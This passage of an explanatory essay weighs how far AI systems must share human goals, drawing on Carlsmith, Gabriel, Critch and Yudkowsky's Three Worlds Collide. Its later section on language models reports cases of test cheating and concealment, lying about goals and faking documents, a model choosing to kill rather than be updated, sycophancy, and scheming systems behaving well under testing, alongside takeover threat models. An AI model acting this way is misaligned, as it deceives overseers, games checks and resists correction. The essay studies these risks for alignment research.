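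People can also agree on a value without sharing a goal. In most countries, the highest-ranked value is loyalty and kindness to the people one is close to, who are different for each respondent. Curry and colleagues likewise count going to war for one's group as a way of helping it. Two armies can agree completely that courage in defence of one's own people is admirable, and this agreement helps keep them fighting. Much of universal human morality therefore consists of self-directed goals, like each runner's wish to win the race.

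### People who lack a common motive

Some people have little of even the most widely shared motive, concern for others. People with psychopathy, a personality condition, typically lack guilt and care little about other people's suffering. A man with severe psychopathy may still want comfort, status and company. He can understand what others want, sometimes very well, and can carry out a plan with a partner, but he lacks the wish for things to go well for his partner too.

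He is still human, and most people would say that he still has rights. His case shows that a being can belong to humanity without the concern for others that most people have. But it supports the case for AI systems less than it seems to, because he belongs by being born human, not because anyone has examined his values and found them close enough. An AI system can't qualify that way, so any claim it has to belong needs a different basis, such as what it wants or how it behaves.

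The case also shows that belonging to humanity is little reason to trust someone. Nobody would give this man control of an elderly relative's savings just because he is a fellow human. People can live alongside him because his powers are roughly equal to theirs, and because there are police, contracts and other people who will notice what he does.

### Do human differences tell us anything about machines?

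The argument from human diversity shows that some difference is compatible with shared goals, but it doesn't show how much, and an AI system might differ too much. Similarly, speakers from Madrid and Buenos Aires understand each other despite their different words and accents, but this is a poor reason to expect either of them to understand Finnish.

People who disagree also share the same biology. Everyone in the surveys had been a helpless child, needed food and sleep, and depended on other people. Schwartz and Bardi use facts like these to explain their results. They suggest, tentatively, that groups fall apart unless their members support one another, so families teach benevolence early and often. Groups also need people to work and solve problems, which helps to explain why independence ranks high. And they have to allow some self-indulgence, or members will stop contributing.

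If this explanation is right, it supports both sides. An AI system with no childhood and no need of company would lack the usual causes of human values, so nobody should assume it has them. But the explanation depends on what groups need as well as on biology. AI systems that relied on long-term cooperation with people might face some of the same pressure to be honest and helpful, though perhaps only while they relied on it.

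### Should people fear one another's values?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people who worry about AI apply a double standard. As Carlsmith describes Hanson's view, they distrust AI systems because the systems' values will be too different from ours, although the same will be true of future humans if nobody intervenes. Carlsmith finds parts of this criticism implausible but thinks it points to a real difficulty. If strong optimisation for slightly wrong values would ruin the future, it is unclear why strong optimisation for other living people's values would not ruin it too.

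Another of Yudkowsky's examples of a ruinous mistake is a future that puts everybody into machines that simulate a perfect life. Carlsmith points out that some of his friends think such futures would be fine. The fragility argument implies that these friends would destroy nearly everything of value if they had complete control. He also compares classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, with negative utilitarians, who want only to prevent suffering. The two groups think in similar ways and read the same blogs, but with unlimited power the first would fill the universe with bliss and the second would prefer it to be empty.

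The writer Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, compares moral systems to train lines that share a track through the city and separate at its edge. Utilitarians, religious believers and defenders of strict moral rules all approve of giving to charity and condemn stealing from the poor. People formed their moral views around familiar cases like these, so agreement about them doesn't predict agreement about what to do with a galaxy. All the surveys described above have the same limitation, because no respondent had the power to take a value to its extreme.

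Carlsmith says that nobody has yet defended the convenient empirical claim that people would come to agree if they thought for long enough. Without that claim, the fragility argument leads to the absurd conclusion that each person should distrust everybody else, and then their own future self, since reading a book or falling in love might change their values slightly. Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky accepts this conclusion. Carlsmith expects that a great many people, even with total control, would create a far better future than one full of paperclips, which suggests that the fragility argument is too strong in its most general form.

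A version of the earlier calculation about company, discovery and comfort shows where it might be too strong. Suppose Ana gives these three goods weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, while Ben gives them 20%, 30% and 50%. With amounts x, y and z of the three goods, Ana's score is x^0.5 × y^0.3 × z^0.2, and Ben's score uses his own weights. They again have 90 units to divide.

| Who decides | Company, discovery, comfort | Ana's score | Ben's score |
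|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 45, 27, 18 | 32.1 | 24.4 |
| Ben | 18, 27, 45 | 24.4 | 32.1 |
| Both, by an even split | 30, 30, 30 | 30 | 30 |
| A stranger who ignores comfort | 45, 45, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ana and Ben have opposite priorities, yet each loses only about a quarter of the possible value if the other takes complete control. Each also does better under the even split than by tossing a coin for control, which would average 28.3. The stranger agrees that company and discovery matter but leaves both Ana and Ben with nothing.

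So it matters whether people give different weights to the same goods or value different goods altogether. Schwartz and Bardi note that people rate most values between fairly and very important, so ordinary disagreement looks more like a difference in weights, as between Ana and Ben. Carlsmith's friends are an exception, because they would give up contact with reality altogether. Disagreements about sexual morality can be worse, because one side sees as a wrong what the other sees as a freedom, and that wrong would count against the score.

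As before, the result depends on multiplying the goods. If Ana and Ben instead added the weighted amounts, Ben would spend all 90 units on comfort, giving Ana a score of 18, compared with the 45 she could get by spending everything on company. No survey has established which kind of formula, if either, describes what people would do with vast resources.

### Why similar power matters

Most people don't worry about what their neighbours would do with unlimited power, because their neighbours will never have it. Carlsmith argues that people live together partly by making sure that nobody gets that much power. Shared moral norms help, but people also depend a good deal on courts, elections, competing interests and the threat of resistance.

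Human biology also limits a dictator, who has to sleep, grows old, and needs soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. Stalin did immense harm even with these limits. An AI system that could copy itself and do its own work might need no human cooperation, and a constitution does little to restrain a ruler who doesn't depend on anyone who might enforce it.

Even if the problem is one of power, Carlsmith thinks that having many AI systems, none of them dominant, can give false comfort. In a world divided between a staple maximiser, a thumbtack maximiser and others like them, power would be balanced, but people might have nothing to trade and no way to defend themselves. He thinks some of the power has to belong to agents who care about good outcomes, though they needn't have all of it.

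A reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay argues, more optimistically, that if adding powerful agents with different values were bad in itself, ordinary population growth would be bad for everyone already alive. The commenter doubts that the average person would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion, even though each person in the smaller world would have a larger share of the power. By the same reasoning, adding billions of AI systems of roughly human ability need not make people worse off.

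The comparison is useful, but new people start as babies, spend years learning local customs, and never become a thousand times more capable than everyone else. The commenter allows that things could go badly if the AI systems were warlike, stayed outside human culture, or formed a natural coalition against people. The two sides disagree mostly about whether those conditions would hold.

How much an AI system needs to share human goals therefore depends on how powerful it is and whether people can control it. A weak system that people can inspect and replace may need only to want the right outcome in its own task. A system that nobody could stop would need values much closer to people's own, or at least a strong and lasting wish that people get what they value.

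### Which human values?

Developers who want an AI system to have "human values" must decide what the phrase means. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six possible targets. To see how they differ, suppose a woman tells a household assistant to keep her diabetic father away from sugar.

| Target | What the assistant follows | What it might do |
|---|---|---|
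| Instructions | Her literal words | Lock up everything sugary, including the glucose tablets he needs in an emergency |
| Expressed intentions | What she meant | Hide the cakes and leave the tablets |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour suggests she wants | Order a cake, because she brings him one every Sunday |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and knew the facts | Allow him a small slice, because his latest test results permit it |
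| Interests | What is objectively best for her | Find a nurse, so that she can stop policing his meals |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines this | Ask the father, because he is an adult and it is his diet |

Disagreement between people matters least for the targets at the top of the table. Neighbours with opposite views can each have an assistant that understands what they mean. But some people intend harm, and Gabriel notes that better information and clearer reasoning won't necessarily help, since on Hume's view both are compatible with any aim.

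Interests are more promising because, according to Gabriel, disagreement about them is fairly narrow. Most people accept that health, food, shelter, education and friendship make a life go better, which fits the finding that people largely agree about which things are good. But they disagree about whose interests come first when interests conflict. The last target requires an answer to that question, as in the case where the assistant has to choose between the daughter and the father.

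More data about human behaviour would not settle the matter either. Gabriel argues that a system can't learn what it ought to do just from what people do or believe, because people may be mistaken. He asks whether such a system should leave out the behaviour of people who are plainly unethical, or "sociopathic". Leaving it out would require a moral standard that did not come from the data.

Even values that nearly everyone shares could be dangerous in a machine. Curry and colleagues count revenge as a form of reciprocity and favouring one's own group as a form of loyalty. An AI system that learned both perfectly might favour other AI systems over people and retaliate against people who harmed those systems. Few people would want an AI system to acquire human values in this sense.

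Bruiger (2021), in *The Value Alignment Problem*, complains that alignment research substitutes a technical project for the older social one of getting people to live in harmony. Gabriel addresses the social question. He thinks the main task is to find principles for AI that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, since building in any single moral doctrine would impose it on everyone who rejects it. He considers three ways to find such principles.

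One approach is to add up people's views, for instance by voting. The French mathematician Condorcet found a problem with this in the eighteenth century. Suppose that three voters rank freedom, safety and equality. The first puts them in that order, the second prefers safety, then equality, then freedom, and the third prefers equality, then freedom, then safety. Two of the three prefer freedom to safety, two prefer safety to equality, and two prefer equality to freedom. Each voter has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. A utility function can't represent a cycle, so there may be no utility function for "what humanity wants" even if there is one for what each person wants.

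Another way is to build on what people already accept, such as human rights, which different traditions support for different reasons. Gabriel sees much merit in this approach, but it again involves a trade-off between agreement and guidance. Rights against violence have wide support but leave many questions open, while rights to goods and services give more guidance but have less support. He cites a survey of 84 documents on AI ethics that found convergence on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but substantial disagreement about what they meant and how to apply them.

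The remaining way comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing principles from behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their moral beliefs and their place in society. Since they might turn out to be anyone, they have no reason to favour one group. Gabriel thinks they would probably want AI to be safe, and might insist that it benefit the world's poorest. But in Gabriel's version they still know that they are human, and they choose the rules for AI systems without any AI system taking part. If some AI systems had interests that counted, a fair version might also have to hide from each party whether it was a human or a machine, and the resulting principles might protect humans less.

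## Three Worlds Collide, a story about merging the values of three species

Parties with different values could combine them, so that they end up wanting the same things. This is more radical than the approach of the people behind Rawls's veil, who keep their different values and look for rules that all of them can accept. Yudkowsky explored what combining values might involve in *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), a novella he wrote to illustrate some points about the nature of morality. The story has two alien species, one weaker than humanity and one much stronger, but no AI systems.

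### What happens in the story

Several centuries from now, a human ship investigates an exploding star and meets an alien ship that has come for the same reason. The aliens, whom the crew call Babyeaters, have friendship, honour, art and science, and have been at peace for centuries. They also eat nearly all of their children, who are old enough to talk and protest, and who each take about a month to die.

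The ship's psychologist works out how the aliens came to eat their children. Their ancestors had hundreds of young at a time and couldn't grow enough food for them, so each tribe thinned out its young together and treated any parent who hid a child as a traitor. The rest of their morality grew out of this practice, and their word for "good" literally means eating children. They send the humans a long text recommending it, partly on the grounds that eating most of one's young speeds up evolution. But they could easily have sped up evolution even more by having thousands of young instead of hundreds, and they never have, which shows that they would want to eat their children whether or not the argument worked.

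The crew wants to rescue the children but can't think of an acceptable way to do it. Then a third ship arrives, carrying a species called the Superhappies. They pass thoughts and memories directly to one another, think perhaps fifteen to thirty times as fast as people, and have abolished pain among themselves. They feel human suffering as if it were their own. They point out that a human child in pain doesn't reflect on what pain means and only wants it to stop. The humans have been saying more or less the same thing about the Babyeaters' children.

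All three species have sympathy and a sense of fairness, and Akon, who commands the human ship, complains that this ought to have been enough. Instead, it gives them just enough in common to "be horrible by each others' standards". Unlike a paperclip maximiser, another moral species can be appalled by what people do and feel a duty to stop them.

The Superhappies propose to change all three species, with compensation for each change:

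| Species | What it gives up | What it takes on |
|---|---|---|
| Babyeaters | Eating children who are self-aware; bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles | Young who run away and protest, but become self-aware only after the hunt |
| Humans | Bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles | Having extra infants and eating most of them before they become self-aware; the Superhappies' form of love |
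| Superhappies | The simplicity of their pleasures, though not the total amount | The same eating of infants; a sense of humour, more complex pleasures and art that humans enjoy |

The Babyeaters refuse, so the Superhappies destroy their ship and prepare to change the species by force. Akon accepts, although the humans have a way to resist. His engineer has just discovered that their own ship's engine can make a star explode. Blowing up the nearest star would kill the crew but stop the Superhappies from reaching the rest of humanity. It would also stop them from reaching the Babyeaters, whose children would go on being eaten, and Akon won't sacrifice those children. He also thinks the offer is fair, and he admits that the humans had never considered compensating the Babyeaters.

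Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In the "Normal Ending", the Superhappies keep their word. Their ships, which people once found hideous, arrive over Earth in shapes that all three species find beautiful. Many people have already killed themselves, and some have killed their children, to avoid the change. Akon goes aboard in tears and lives happily ever after.

In the "True Ending", the Confessor, an officer who guards the crew's sanity, knocks Akon unconscious. He and the other officers fly back to an inhabited human system and destroy its star instead, killing themselves and fifteen billion other people. There is time to evacuate less than a tenth of the children. One officer's last message is "To live, and occasionally be unhappy!" The explosion cuts the Superhappies' only route to Earth and the rest of humanity, but they can still reach the Babyeaters and save their young.

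### Why readers liked the wrong ending

*Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, an unsigned essay on the fiction wiki All The Tropes, says that one of the most common reactions to the story is to prefer the Normal Ending. Nobody seems to have counted, but many of the original readers did say they preferred it. According to the essay, people dread this kind of bargain because they imagine "wireheading", in which an electrode stimulates the brain's pleasure centres and the subject loses interest in everything else. Unlike wireheads, the Superhappies have friends, make discoveries and create new things. They came to the star out of curiosity, and their science is better than anyone else's. Yudkowsky meant to show that people should not let anyone simplify what they value, but he made the Superhappies too appealing.

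The True Ending's fifteen billion deaths also count against it, since that is a lot of deaths to accept for the right to occasional unhappiness. And some readers felt closer to the Superhappies than to the humans in the story, who have legalised non-consensual sex. The Confessor, who is old enough to remember the twenty-first century, reveals that his generation nearly attempted a revolt over that law. Human values had therefore changed a great deal before any alien arrived. He concludes that people his age may advise but must never rule.

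Other readers thought the bargain looked good only because the story stops too soon. One suspected that the changes would continue until the result was much more Superhappy than human, and thought more of humanity might survive if people made the changes to themselves. In the comments on *In Praise of Baby-Eating* (2009), a blog post by the novelist Peter Watts, another reader called the offer an illusion of choice. That reader said people would have to eat their children and like it, and the Superhappies would learn to tell jokes in return.

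### Tolerance, trade and alteration

The humans could have tolerated the Babyeaters, leaving them alone while still thinking them wrong. Tolerance doesn't require shared goals. It suits neighbours whose practices affect only themselves, but the Babyeaters' children had not agreed to be eaten, and two of the ship's officers were ready to go to war for them.

The Superhappies could have tolerated humans too. Their spokeswoman says that if they meet a species they cannot repair, they will change their own sympathy so that its pain no longer hurts them but they still want to relieve it. They regard this as a last resort.

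Trade changes what the parties do but not what they want. The humans might have agreed to give every injured child a full anaesthetic in exchange for better medicine, while still believing that a little pain does no harm. Proposals to give AI systems legal rights so that they can trade with people rely on the same idea. But trade requires each side to have something the other wants, and the crew realises that the Superhappies have little use for human labour or capital.

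The Superhappies' own proposal is like a trade in which each party changes its values in exchange for changes in the others' values. A party to an ordinary trade can go back to its old ways when the agreement ends, and probably will if it becomes much stronger than its partner. Someone who has come to want the compromise no longer has a reason to go back. This makes changing values by far the most stable of these arrangements, but only because it leaves nobody who would object to the result.

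### Are their goals met or replaced?

The people who go through with the change will be glad afterwards. Akon expects the survivors to regret that some parents killed their children, and also that nobody ate the infants among them. Their later approval isn't evidence that the bargain gave them what they wanted, because the Superhappies could have made them approve of anything, even paperclips, by altering what they care about.

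It makes more sense to judge the result by the values people held before the change, and then the answer differs from goal to goal. A mother who wants her son never to be in pain again gets what she hoped for, but a widow who wants to go on missing her husband does not, even if she no longer minds. Nobody on Earth had wanted to eat infants, so that goal is new. The Superhappies' interest in art and humour is a gain by present human standards, because people who love these things would be pleased to see a vast civilisation take them up.

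One objection is that people's values often change without anyone saying that their goals have been replaced. A boy who hates reading may grow up to be a novelist. But people can also want a change in advance. A man who wishes he liked exercise meets one of his goals by taking a pill that makes him enjoy it. His case differs from that of a man whose doctor slips the pill into his coffee, though both will be equally happy at the gym.

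Akon's consent falls somewhere between the two. He agreed under an obvious threat and on behalf of billions of people whom nobody had asked. The Superhappies saw no problem with this because they took one commander's decision as good evidence of what other commanders would do. Yet a quarter of his own crew killed themselves when they learned the terms.

It is even less clear whose values count as the Babyeaters' values. Each year they eat about ten times as many children as there are adults, and the children want to live. If the merger had counted every individual with desires, eating children might not have been a Babyeater value.

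### The mathematics of merging

Most theories of merging leave the parties as they are and ask what a new agent should want if it acts for both. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two nations, or a couple buying a household robot, who need a single machine to serve them both. The simplest answer is a weighted sum, which the economist John Harsanyi recommended for groups in general:

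U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

U is the merged utility function, U₁ and U₂ are the parties' own utility functions, and the weights w₁ and w₂, which add up to 1, determine how much each party counts.

Harsanyi's sum is a good choice because, if the parties share the same beliefs, a plan is Pareto optimal exactly when it maximises the sum for some choice of weights. A plan is Pareto optimal if no other plan would be better for both parties. Each possible plan can be drawn as a point on a graph, with one party's expected utility along the bottom and the other's up the side. If the machine can also choose between plans at random, the points fill a shape without dents. A ruler slid in from the top right first touches this shape at a Pareto optimal plan, and the tilt of the ruler corresponds to the weights.

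This doesn't settle which weights to use. As Critch points out, a machine that serves one party and ignores the other is Pareto optimal too.

Suppose one agent wants paperclips, another wants staples, and they have 100 units of metal to divide. They give paperclips a weight of 0.99 and staples a weight of 0.01, because those are the agents' chances of winning a fight. How they divide the metal then depends on how much each agent values an extra unit when it already has plenty.

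If their utilities are linear, every unit is worth as much as the last. The merged agent maximises 0.99p + 0.01s and makes 100 paperclips and no staples, just as the agent that added up its goods spent nothing on comfort. If their utilities are logarithmic, each extra unit is worth less than the one before. The merged agent then maximises 0.99 ln p + 0.01 ln s, and stops shifting metal when the last unit is worth the same in either use:

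0.99/p = 0.01/s

This gives p = 99s, or 99 paperclips and 1 staple.

A fight would destroy 20 units and leave the other 80 to the winner. On average, it would produce 0.99 × 80 = 79.2 paperclips and 0.01 × 80 = 0.8 staples. Both agents would do better with the 99-to-1 split than with a fight. Only the paperclip agent would do better with the linear merger, so a staple agent that cared about average quantities would rather fight with a 1% chance of winning.

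| Arrangement | Paperclips | Staples |
|---|---|---|
| Fight, on average | 79.2 | 0.8 |
| Merger, linear utilities | 100 | 0 |
| Merger, square-root utilities | 99.99 | 0.01 |
| Merger, logarithmic utilities | 99 | 1 |
| Merger, linear, with the staple agent's utilities multiplied by 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Merger, logarithmic, with the staple agent's utilities multiplied by 100 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

In the square-root case, the staple agent would narrowly prefer the merger, even though it would get only about a hundredth of a unit, compared with an average of 0.8 from the fight. Its utility from the merger is √0.0102, or about 0.101, while its expected utility from the fight is 0.01 × √80, or about 0.089. An agent that gains less from each extra unit will accept a very small share to avoid the risk of getting nothing. With logarithmic utilities, it would accept any guaranteed amount above zero, because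 the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

The last two rows are more troubling because they show that multiplying all of an agent's utilities by 100 can change the merger enormously, even though it doesn't change the agent's preferences, since the numbers only represent its choices. A promise to give human values "a weight of 1%" therefore means nothing until the parties agree on a scale. They could set each agent's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1, but this isn't possible with a logarithmic utility that has no lowest value. They would also have to prevent cheating because, as Critch notes, a party may gain by exaggerating how well it would do without a deal or by misreporting its beliefs.

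Linear agents also have trouble choosing a split. Both would rather accept any split that gives staples between 0.8 and 20.8 of the 100 units than fight, but maximizing the weighted sum can't single one out. If the weights differ at all, one side gets everything, and if they are equal, every split scores the same. Critch mentions this problem and suggests altering the utility functions very slightly so that they curve. The parties must still bargain over the 20 units they save by not fighting.

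Repeated mergers can also dilute a party's original values. A commenter on Watts's post wondered how many species the Superhappies could blend with before they stopped being super happy. If they gave each new species' values half the weight, their original values would have a weight of 1 in 1,024 after ten mergers.

### When the parties disagree about the facts

So far, the two parties have had the same beliefs. Critch's main result is about parties who know they disagree but haven't been able to resolve it. He shows that a machine with fixed weights will then usually miss opportunities that both parties would have wanted it to take.

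In his example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. An even split gives each a utility of 20. But they could agree that Alice gets the whole cake if it looks red and Bob gets it if it looks green. Each then expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27.

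No fixed pair of weights produces this plan. If Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot always cuts the cake in half. If her weight is larger, she always gets the whole cake, and if it is smaller, Bob does. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two of these options rate equally, but however the robot chooses between them, it can't make both Alice and Bob as happy as the bet does.

To be Pareto optimal, the machine has to judge each party's prospects by that party's own beliefs, and multiply each party's weight by the probability that party assigned to what the machine later observes. If Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each and the cake looks red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, a ratio of nine to one, so she gets the cake. A rational person updates beliefs in the same way, but here the better forecaster also gains control over the machine's goals.

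Suppose the staple agent starts with a weight of 0.01, and three times in a row it assigns 90% probability to what actually happens while the paperclip agent assigns 10%. The odds against the staple agent change from 99:1 to 99:729. It now has 88% of the weight and, with logarithmic utilities, gets 88 of the 100 units.

People who merged their interests with those of a much better forecaster could lose their share in the same way. If they began with half the weight, and the AI system gave twice as much probability as they did to each of ten observations, they would end up with about a thousandth of the weight. They would have agreed to these terms because each side expects to win the bet. They could protect themselves by adopting the machine's forecasts, since weights don't move between parties with the same beliefs, but they would need to trust the machine to report its beliefs honestly.

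### Does a guaranteed share count as sharing?

Suppose people take the place of the staple agent and secure one unit in a hundred. The merged agent will spend that unit on what people care about without being threatened or offered anything in return, because human values are among the things it wants for their own sake. This is a partial sharing of goals, like the overlap between the angling club and the bird sanctuary. It would also be more dependable than trade, since the merged agent would have no separate goal to return to once it no longer needed people.

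The paperclip maximiser that agreed to the merger never came to share the other side's values, though. It gave up one unit to avoid losing twenty, and the weights depended only on who would have won the fight. The Superhappies seem to have had a different motive, because Akon believes they would have made the same offer from a weaker position. AI systems that merged with one another, as some forecasters expect, would not have the maximiser's reason to include human values if people were too weak to put up a fight.

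Even a generous share would depend on how the formula defined what people want. If it meant whatever they want at the time, the merged agent could raise its score most easily by changing them. It could make them love paperclips, turn all 100 units into paperclips and count both sides as fully satisfied, even though it had replaced the human goals it was supposed to meet. This would fail if the formula referred to what people valued before the merger. But then their descendants would have to live with those values for good, including any they had come to see as mistakes. The Confessor's generation considered imposing its values on the future by force, but he came to believe that the choice belonged to the young.

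## Language models, built unlike us and trained on our writing

Nobody has yet bargained with an AI system over a merger of values, but companies have trained the most widely used systems on a vast amount of human writing. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, has no body, childhood or ancestors, yet it can comfort a widow or argue about fairness in terms people recognise. It may hold some human goals, only imitate people who hold them, or have strange drives of its own that usually lead to the same behaviour.

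### How a language model gets its dispositions

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a passage. The model assigns a probability to each word that might come next. An automatic procedure then slightly adjusts billions of numbers inside the model so that the actual next word would have had a higher probability. After "The nurse held the frightened boy's", for instance, "hand" becomes more likely and "invoice" less likely. After training on billions of documents, the model can continue almost any text, whether a sermon, a ransom note or a scientific paper.

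Because such a model will imitate dishonest writers as readily as honest ones, developers then train it to answer as a helpful assistant. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answers they prefer more likely. Developers also reward models for completing tasks that a computer can check, such as writing code that passes a set of tests.

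Neither stage puts a goal into the model directly. Both reward behaviour, and many motives can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a man asks a model to review his plan for a restaurant. A model that wanted him to do well would warn him that the rent is too high. A model playing the part of a good adviser would do the same, and so might a model that sought approval, because most people approve of useful criticism. The approval-seeking model would behave differently only if the man couldn't bear criticism, in which case it would tell him the plan was brilliant.

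### The case for alien drives

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book that training produces strange drives. Carlsmith laid out their argument in steps in a December 2025 talk. AI systems built with anything like current methods will have a tangle of alien drives that happen to produce highly rewarded behaviour in training. The world these systems most want will be worth almost nothing to people. A superintelligent system of this kind could take over the world and get what it wants. The conclusion is that if people build superintelligence with these methods, they will lose nearly everything they care about.

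The book's main analogy is with evolution. Natural selection "trained" humans to pass on their genes, and prehistoric people did this fairly well, but their descendants invented contraception and birth rates fell sharply. Soares used the same analogy on the podcast Clearer Thinking when the host asked why helpful chatbots shouldn't give people hope.

In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that current models are helpful to most users most of the time. Since a model with alien drives would be helpful too in ordinary conditions, they look at unusual ones. They list six kinds of misconduct:

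- An early version of Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from the company Anthropic, lied about its goals, faked legal documents and left itself secret notes. Anthropic said that the final version's behaviour was roughly in line with that of other models already in use.
- In a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic constructed, nine out of ten models from several companies chose to kill a person rather than undergo an update, or at least acted out that choice.
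- Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on hard programming tasks by returning the answers that the tests expected. One user reported that it apologised when caught and then cheated again in places that were harder to spot.
- Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Several chatbots encouraged users' delusions, in some cases to the point of psychosis or suicide.

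Of these cases, the delusions are the most useful for Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, because they show that what a model does can differ from what it knows. Models readily say that encouraging someone's delusions is harmful, yet some have done it six hours into a conversation. Yudkowsky and Soares, who admit that they are speculating, suggest that a model may lose track of this knowledge in a long conversation, or may be pursuing something other than the user's good, such as a certain kind of satisfied reply.

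The list shows that models behave well inconsistently. It is weaker evidence that their drives are alien, because people also cheat in tests, flatter customers, repeat bigotry and blackmail those who threaten them. A model that imitated people, including bad ones, would do most of the same things. Other behaviour is harder to explain this way. Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly walled Minecraft players into a small box to protect them. In transcripts that Carlsmith read in his talk, a model deciding whether to cheat keeps repeating phrases like "they parted illusions" and "disclaim marinade". Carlsmith finds this creepy but isn't sure how to interpret it.

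Yudkowsky and Soares also say that a model's friendly talk is poor evidence that it is friendly, because developers train models until they talk that way. Asking a model to play a sea captain doesn't turn it into one. They are right, and the same caution applies to bad behaviour. The testers who reported scheming by an early version of Opus 4 had given it instructions that invited such reasoning, so it may have been playing a part too.

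### How alien is a mind trained on human text?

Carlsmith wrote a long essay in reply to the book shortly before taking a job at Anthropic. He thinks it plausible that current models have strange motives, but he is less sure than Yudkowsky and Soares are.

A language model may come to share human goals partly because it learns what people mean by "honesty" and "harm" while learning to predict text, before anyone rewards it for good conduct. Early humans, by contrast, had no concept of a gene, so natural selection could not have made them care about spreading their genes as such. Carlsmith acknowledges that a model can understand honesty without caring about it. But its motives are more likely to form around honesty if it already has the concept.

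*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a related objection to the evolution analogy. Developers choose a model's training data, much as breeders control the environment their animals grow up in, whereas natural selection involves no planning. The breeding analogy is better but not entirely reassuring, since breeders have produced dogs that can hardly breathe as well as affectionate ones.

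Carlsmith calls a motive "human-like" if it is built from human concepts, even if no human has it. He points out that a true paperclip maximiser would qualify, since people know what a paperclip is. His point about early concepts therefore gives reason to think that developers can aim a model at goals they understand, but not that a model will share their goals without such efforts.

He also questions calling a model alien because of its internal mechanisms, since the behaviour of the whole system is what matters. Nobody fully understands the complex mechanisms behind a model's behaviour or a person's. A program that labels photographs may rely on very different cues from those a person uses, and the right changes to a picture of a gorilla can make the program label it a school bus. The program can still be reliable enough for everyday use, even on kinds of photographs it wasn't trained on.

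Carlsmith thinks pessimists often count only the evidence that supports their view. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love to a journalist and threatened a professor. If people took such episodes as a sign that alignment is hard, he argues, they should take the scarcity of similar ones since then as a sign that it is easier than they feared. He adds that when models misbehave, they mostly seem to be trying to finish a task, stay helpful, play a role or survive. As of December 2025, he knew of no model that had begun scheming because it had reasoned that its ideal world would be worthless to people. He said this could change within six months.

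His point about the evidence is fair, but motives that people recognise aren't necessarily safe. The wish to survive is as human as any goal, and it can turn those who have it into rivals, as with the two agents who shared one power supply. A model that had learned this wish from human writing might be dangerous because it resembled people.

### Refusing an action and pursuing an outcome

Carlsmith's main argument does not depend on models being human-like. He grants that their motives may be strange and asks what people need those motives to do. Yudkowsky uses the term "sovereign" for an AI system that people could safely leave to run the whole future without ever correcting it. Such a system would need almost exactly the right values, because value is fragile. Carlsmith would rather build systems that follow instructions, let people correct them and refuse to seize power.

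These systems would need a different form of motive. Someone who wants there to be as few lies as possible will tell one lie to prevent five, but someone with a rule against lying considers only whether the present action is a lie, and will refuse even if that leads to five lies later. Carlsmith wants an AI system's refusal to seize power to work like this rule. The system could still work towards a distant outcome, such as a company's profits over ten years, but only because its instructions were to do so.

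He then imagines two AI systems. One cares about honesty, and the other cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same honest behaviour throughout training. The second system is a little alien, but it may be just as safe. Similarly, two honest shop assistants might disagree about whether a true but misleading answer is a lie, and their employer could still trust both to handle money.

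Small errors in a concept matter much more when a system searches for whatever fits the concept best. A program with a slightly odd concept of cats can recognise nearly every cat, but the image it rates as most catlike may not look like a cat to people. Carlsmith thinks refusing harmful actions is more like recognising cats, while running the future according to a set of values is more like looking for the most catlike image.

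A rough calculation shows where this argument is strong and where it is weak. Suppose that a system in unfamiliar situations recognises and refuses 99% of the harmful plans it should refuse, and that its mistakes are independent of one another. If it considers only one harmful plan, there is a 1% chance that its scruples will fail to rule the plan out. But if it badly wants some outcome, it may go on looking for ways to reach it. The chance that at least one of n harmful plans gets past its scruples is

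1 − 0.99ⁿ

| Harmful plans considered | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% |

AI researchers call this the problem of the nearest unblocked neighbour, and Carlsmith counts it among the biggest difficulties for his proposal. It becomes much less serious if developers can limit what the system can do. If every plan needed three separate harmful steps, the chance that the system would misjudge all three steps in any of 1,000 plans would be only about 0.1%.

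That reassuring figure depends on the mistakes being independent, and strange concepts make independence less likely. If a system's idea of lying leaves out misleading silences, it might misjudge all three steps for the same reason. Carlsmith accepts that strange motives are harder to predict, which makes it harder to know where a system's blind spots are.

The other big difficulty is how much weight to give the refusal. A large enough prize will outweigh a dislike of lying that is too weak, but one that is too strong may make the system too cautious to be useful, since almost anything it says could mislead somebody. Carlsmith also worries that a scheming system would behave well in tests to mislead the testers, and that very intelligent minds may strongly tend to resist being obedient servants. Even a human-like model might pose this problem, because a person would have good reason to object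 if others could retrain them or shut them down at will.

He concludes that strange motives don't make disaster certain, but that having to rely on them in a superintelligence would be "an extremely scary situation". He hopes that moderately capable systems, about as obedient as those of 2025, will help researchers find a better method before anyone has to rely on such motives. The kind of system he wants could share none of humanity's final goals, as long as it refused to pursue its own in certain ways.

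### What models say, choose and represent

Researchers have also tried to measure the values of language models. They can record a model's statements, its choices between options, or its internal activity.

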